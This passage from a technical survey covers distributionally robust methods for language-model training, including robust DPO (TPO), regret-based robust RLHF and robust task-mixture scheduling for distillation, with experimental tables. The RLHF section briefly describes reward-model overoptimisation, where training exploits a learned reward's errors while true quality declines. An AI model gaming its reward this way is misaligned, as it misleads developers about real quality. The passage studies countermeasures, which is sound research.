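where d is a divergence such as KL and ν ≥ 0 sets the strength of the penalty. With the KL penalty, the adversary's weights are proportional to e^(R_c/ν). If two sources differ in risk by 0.1, the worse one gets 2.7 times the weight of the other at ν = 0.1 and about 22,000 times at ν = 0.01. With ν = 0 the method is plain Group DRO.

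Cao and colleagues prove a guarantee for their algorithm when it trains a single artificial neuron on well-behaved inputs, which is very far from a language model. The loss is not convex, and some labels may be arbitrarily wrong. Under the mix that is worst for the optimal solution, the algorithm's loss is at most a constant multiple of the optimal solution's highest loss in any context, plus a small error. The constant is greater than one, and no polynomial-time algorithm can bring it down to one in this setting. Up to logarithmic factors, the algorithm needs about as many samples as convex Group DRO. It also extrapolates the recent trend in the adversary's weights, which takes little memory because there are only as many weights as contexts. Cao and colleagues report promising results from using the same update in language-model pretraining. The penalty pulls towards equal weights, whatever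 the sources' shares of the data, and the developer chooses ν.

### Preferences from different groups

In post-training, the context weights can be estimated from usage data. If a company draws conversations at random from its service, a user group's share of the sample estimates its share of use. If the company instead decides how many examples to collect from each group, it has chosen the shares, as with the 40 scans from each hospital.

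Much post-training data consists of comparisons, in which a person or an automatic judge sees two responses to a prompt and picks the better one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a copy of a reference model to favour the preferred response more strongly than the reference does. The margin M measures how much more strongly, and the loss is log(1 + e^(−M)).

Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, added three ambiguity sets to DPO in October 2026, extending the two-level sets described earlier:

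- The group weights may lie within a chosen total variation distance of the training proportions.
- The prompts in each group may change within a Wasserstein ball. In practice, the adversary slightly alters the numbers that represent a prompt inside the model.
- For each comparison, the label may be wrong with a probability of up to s.

The set for labels has a simple solution. Reversing a label changes the loss from log(1 + e^(−M)) to log(1 + e^M), which is an increase of exactly M. The adversary therefore uses its full allowance when M is positive and none of it when M is negative, so the loss becomes

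log(1 + e^(−M)) + s·max(M, 0).

Ordinary DPO always favors a larger margin, but this loss is lowest at a margin of ln((1−s)/s), which is 4.6 for s = 1% and 2.2 for s = 10%. It therefore doesn't push the model to complete confidence in any one label.

Jian and Yang prove a bound on how far the learned parameters can be from the solution of the same robust problem with unlimited data and the same radii. The bound is of order n_min^(−1/4), where n_min is the number of comparisons in the smallest group, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many comparisons from that group. The theorem doesn't show whether the radii suit the deployment, and it assumes a simple log-linear model and comparisons varied enough to determine every parameter.

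The proof contains a tighter bound, which averages the groups' errors, weighted by their shares in the worst mix in the set, instead of taking the largest error. In Jian and Yang's experiments, six groups make up 40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 7% and 3% of the data. With a total variation radius of 0.1, the smallest group's weight could rise to only 13%. If the other constants are equal across groups, the tighter bound is about a third lower than the one based on the largest error. A smaller set of mixes limits the damage from a poorly sampled group, although the rate remains n_min^(−1/4).

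In the experiments, a language model completed the opening words of short social-media texts, and a reward model scored how much fear and anger the completions expressed. A clustering algorithm defined the six groups. One test kept the groups in their training proportions, and another made them equally common. The table gives the share of comparisons that a model with half a billion parameters got right.

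| Ambiguity sets | Training proportions, average | Equal groups, average | Equal groups, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (DPO) | 86.9% | 81.8% | 76.2% |
| Group weights only | 84.9% | 83.0% | 76.8% |
| Prompts only | 85.9% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| Labels only | 85.6% | 82.8% | 78.0% |
| All three | 87.0% | 84.6% | 81.7% |

The set for group weights lost two points under the old mix and gained about one under the new, a trade-off that theory predicts. The set for prompts helped the worst group much more, even though the prompts hadn't changed in this test, so it probably works partly as general regularisation. Results varied between models. For another model, with one billion parameters, the three sets together raised average accuracy with equal groups from 88.2% to 89.1% and left worst-group accuracy at about 83.5%.

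Jian and Yang chose the radii by trying several values and keeping those with the best average accuracy on validation data. That data had the training proportions and no shift of any kind, so it contained no information about how large a shift to expect. For the group weights they tried radii from 0.01 to 0.2, but the equal mix used in the test lies 0.32 from the training mix, so the set never contained it. Guarding against a smaller change in roughly the right direction still seems to have helped.

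The differences were small on six general benchmarks. A billion-parameter model averaged 28.3 with DPO, 28.8 with the three sets and 29.0 with Dr.DPO, an earlier robust method that targets noisy comparisons.

### Regret when the reward itself is uncertain

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward model to human comparisons and then train the language model to earn a high reward. The reward model only approximates the true quality of responses, and training tends to exploit its errors. The learned reward then keeps rising while the true quality peaks and then declines.

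Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that different users would reward the same response differently. Only the average reward over users matters for the choice of policy, so an unknown mix of users can make the learned reward wrong, as can scarce comparisons and responses unlike any that people have judged. Their ambiguity set covers all these errors at once. For each prompt, it contains every reward function whose absolute differences from the learned one sum to at most δ over all possible responses.

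Regret here compares a policy with the best one under the same reward function. Let r_i be the learned reward of response i and π_i the probability that the model gives it. The worst-case regret is then

δ + max_i (r_i − δ·π_i) − Σ_i π_i·r_i.

The adversary adds its whole budget to a single response that has a high learned reward but that the model seldom gives. The model guards against this by spreading its probability over several good responses, with more on the better ones.

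An example with two responses shows how this differs from minimising the worst-case risk, which here means maximising the worst-case reward. Suppose the learned rewards are 1 and 0.8. The table gives the probability of the first response under each rule.

| δ | Worst-case regret | Worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 50% |

Once δ exceeds the gap of 0.2, the rule for worst-case reward no longer depends on which response the reward model scores higher. The regret rule still uses that ranking and moves gradually toward equal probabilities as δ grows.

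There are too many possible responses to list, so the method samples several for each prompt. The robust correction then amounts to a bonus for responses with a high learned reward and a low probability. Wang and colleagues scored the trained models with a separate "gold" reward that stands in for true quality. Its highest value during training was 1.43 for the regret method and 0.79 for worst-case reward. Two standard methods without an ambiguity set, GRPO and PPO, reached 1.27 and 1.20. A developer who can see only the learned reward won't know when the gold reward peaks.

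The best version adjusted δ during training according to the model's KL divergence from its starting point. This is sensible, since the reward model is least reliable on responses unlike those it was trained on. But δ then measures how far the reward model has to extrapolate, and does not depend directly on the number of human comparisons used to train it.

### Mathematics, code and instructions

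When the contexts are tasks, the developers choose each task's weight and can change it during training. In *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a student model with three billion parameters to imitate three specialist models, one each for mathematics, code and instruction following. The student writes a response, and the method measures how much the student's predictions diverge from those of the specialist for that task. The average divergence is the task's loss.

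The first experiment used ordinary Group DRO, with each task's loss divided by its level early in training. The task with the highest loss changed 52 times in 145 steps. Excluding a few steps with extreme values, the losses of the two worst tasks differed by less than one standard deviation of the noise on more than half of the steps. A brief surge in the code loss raised that task's weight from 30% to 56%, and the weight stayed there even after code was no longer the worst task. Group DRO carries its weights forward from step to step, so one extreme loss affects all later weights.

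Their own scheduler, from November 2026, computes the weights in three stages:

1. It limits how far each new loss may lie from the recent median.
2. It gives more weight to tasks that are improving quickly and still have far to go. When the differences between tasks are small compared with the noise, the weights stay close to equal.
3. It shifts weight towards tasks that have become worse, using w(c) ∝ p(c)·e^(η·h_c). Here p(c) is the weight from stage 2, h_c is the logarithm of the ratio between the task's current loss and its lowest loss so far, and η is a constant.

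Stage 3 is the robust part, and its weights are the worst-case mix within a KL ball around p. It measures the student against the best level the student has already reached, rather than the lowest achievable risk. A task the student has barely begun to learn has h_c near zero, so its weight depends on stage 2.

The table shows accuracy on one benchmark per task and the average over six benchmarks.

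| Method | Mathematics (AIME 2024) | Code (LiveCodeBench v6) | Instructions (IFEval) | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 23.3% | 21.3% | 72.4% | 30.5% |
| Group DRO | 23.9% | 22.1% | 74.0% | 31.9% |
| Weights that follow progress | 24.8% | 22.3% | 74.2% | 32.1% |
| Chen and colleagues | 26.7% | 23.0% | 74.7% | 32.9% |
| The same without stage 3 | 26.2% | 22.9% | 75.7% | 32.9% |

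Group DRO, though unstable, beat fixed weights on all six benchmarks. But removing the robust stage from Chen and colleagues' scheduler left the average score unchanged, while removing the noise adjustment in stage 2 lowered it to 32.3%. Each variant was run only once, so small differences mean little. Still, most of the improvement over Group DRO seems to come from handling noise better, and little from optimizing for the worst case.

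### Where the radii come from

None of these methods sets the range of context weights from the number of samples in each context.

| Method | Centre of the set | What sets its size |
|---|---|---|
| DoReMi | None | Every mix is possible |
| Cao and colleagues | Equal weights | A penalty that the developer chooses |
| Jian and Yang | Training proportions | Accuracy on validation data |
| Wang and colleagues | Learned reward | A budget δ, which can follow the model's drift |
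| Chen and colleagues | Weights that follow progress | Constants that the developer chooses |

Chen and colleagues come closest to accounting for estimation error in the weights, because stage 2 uses a standard error computed during training. With more responses per step, the standard error would shrink and the weights could move further from equal. But it measures error in the losses, and the developers chose the constant that determines how much noise the scheduler ignores. ByDoRe has no ambiguity set.

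If a company had to estimate its mix of users from a small sample, the sample counts would be a natural basis for the radius. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 randomly chosen conversations, assign each to one of six user groups and find 30 from the smallest. Agrawal's bound gives a 99% KL radius of 0.022 bits, so this group's weight could rise from 3% to at most 7%. A total variation radius of 0.1 would let it rise to 13%. The company could replace Jian and Yang's set for group weights with this KL set and leave the rest of their method unchanged. It would still need a separate allowance for changes in who uses the model after the review.
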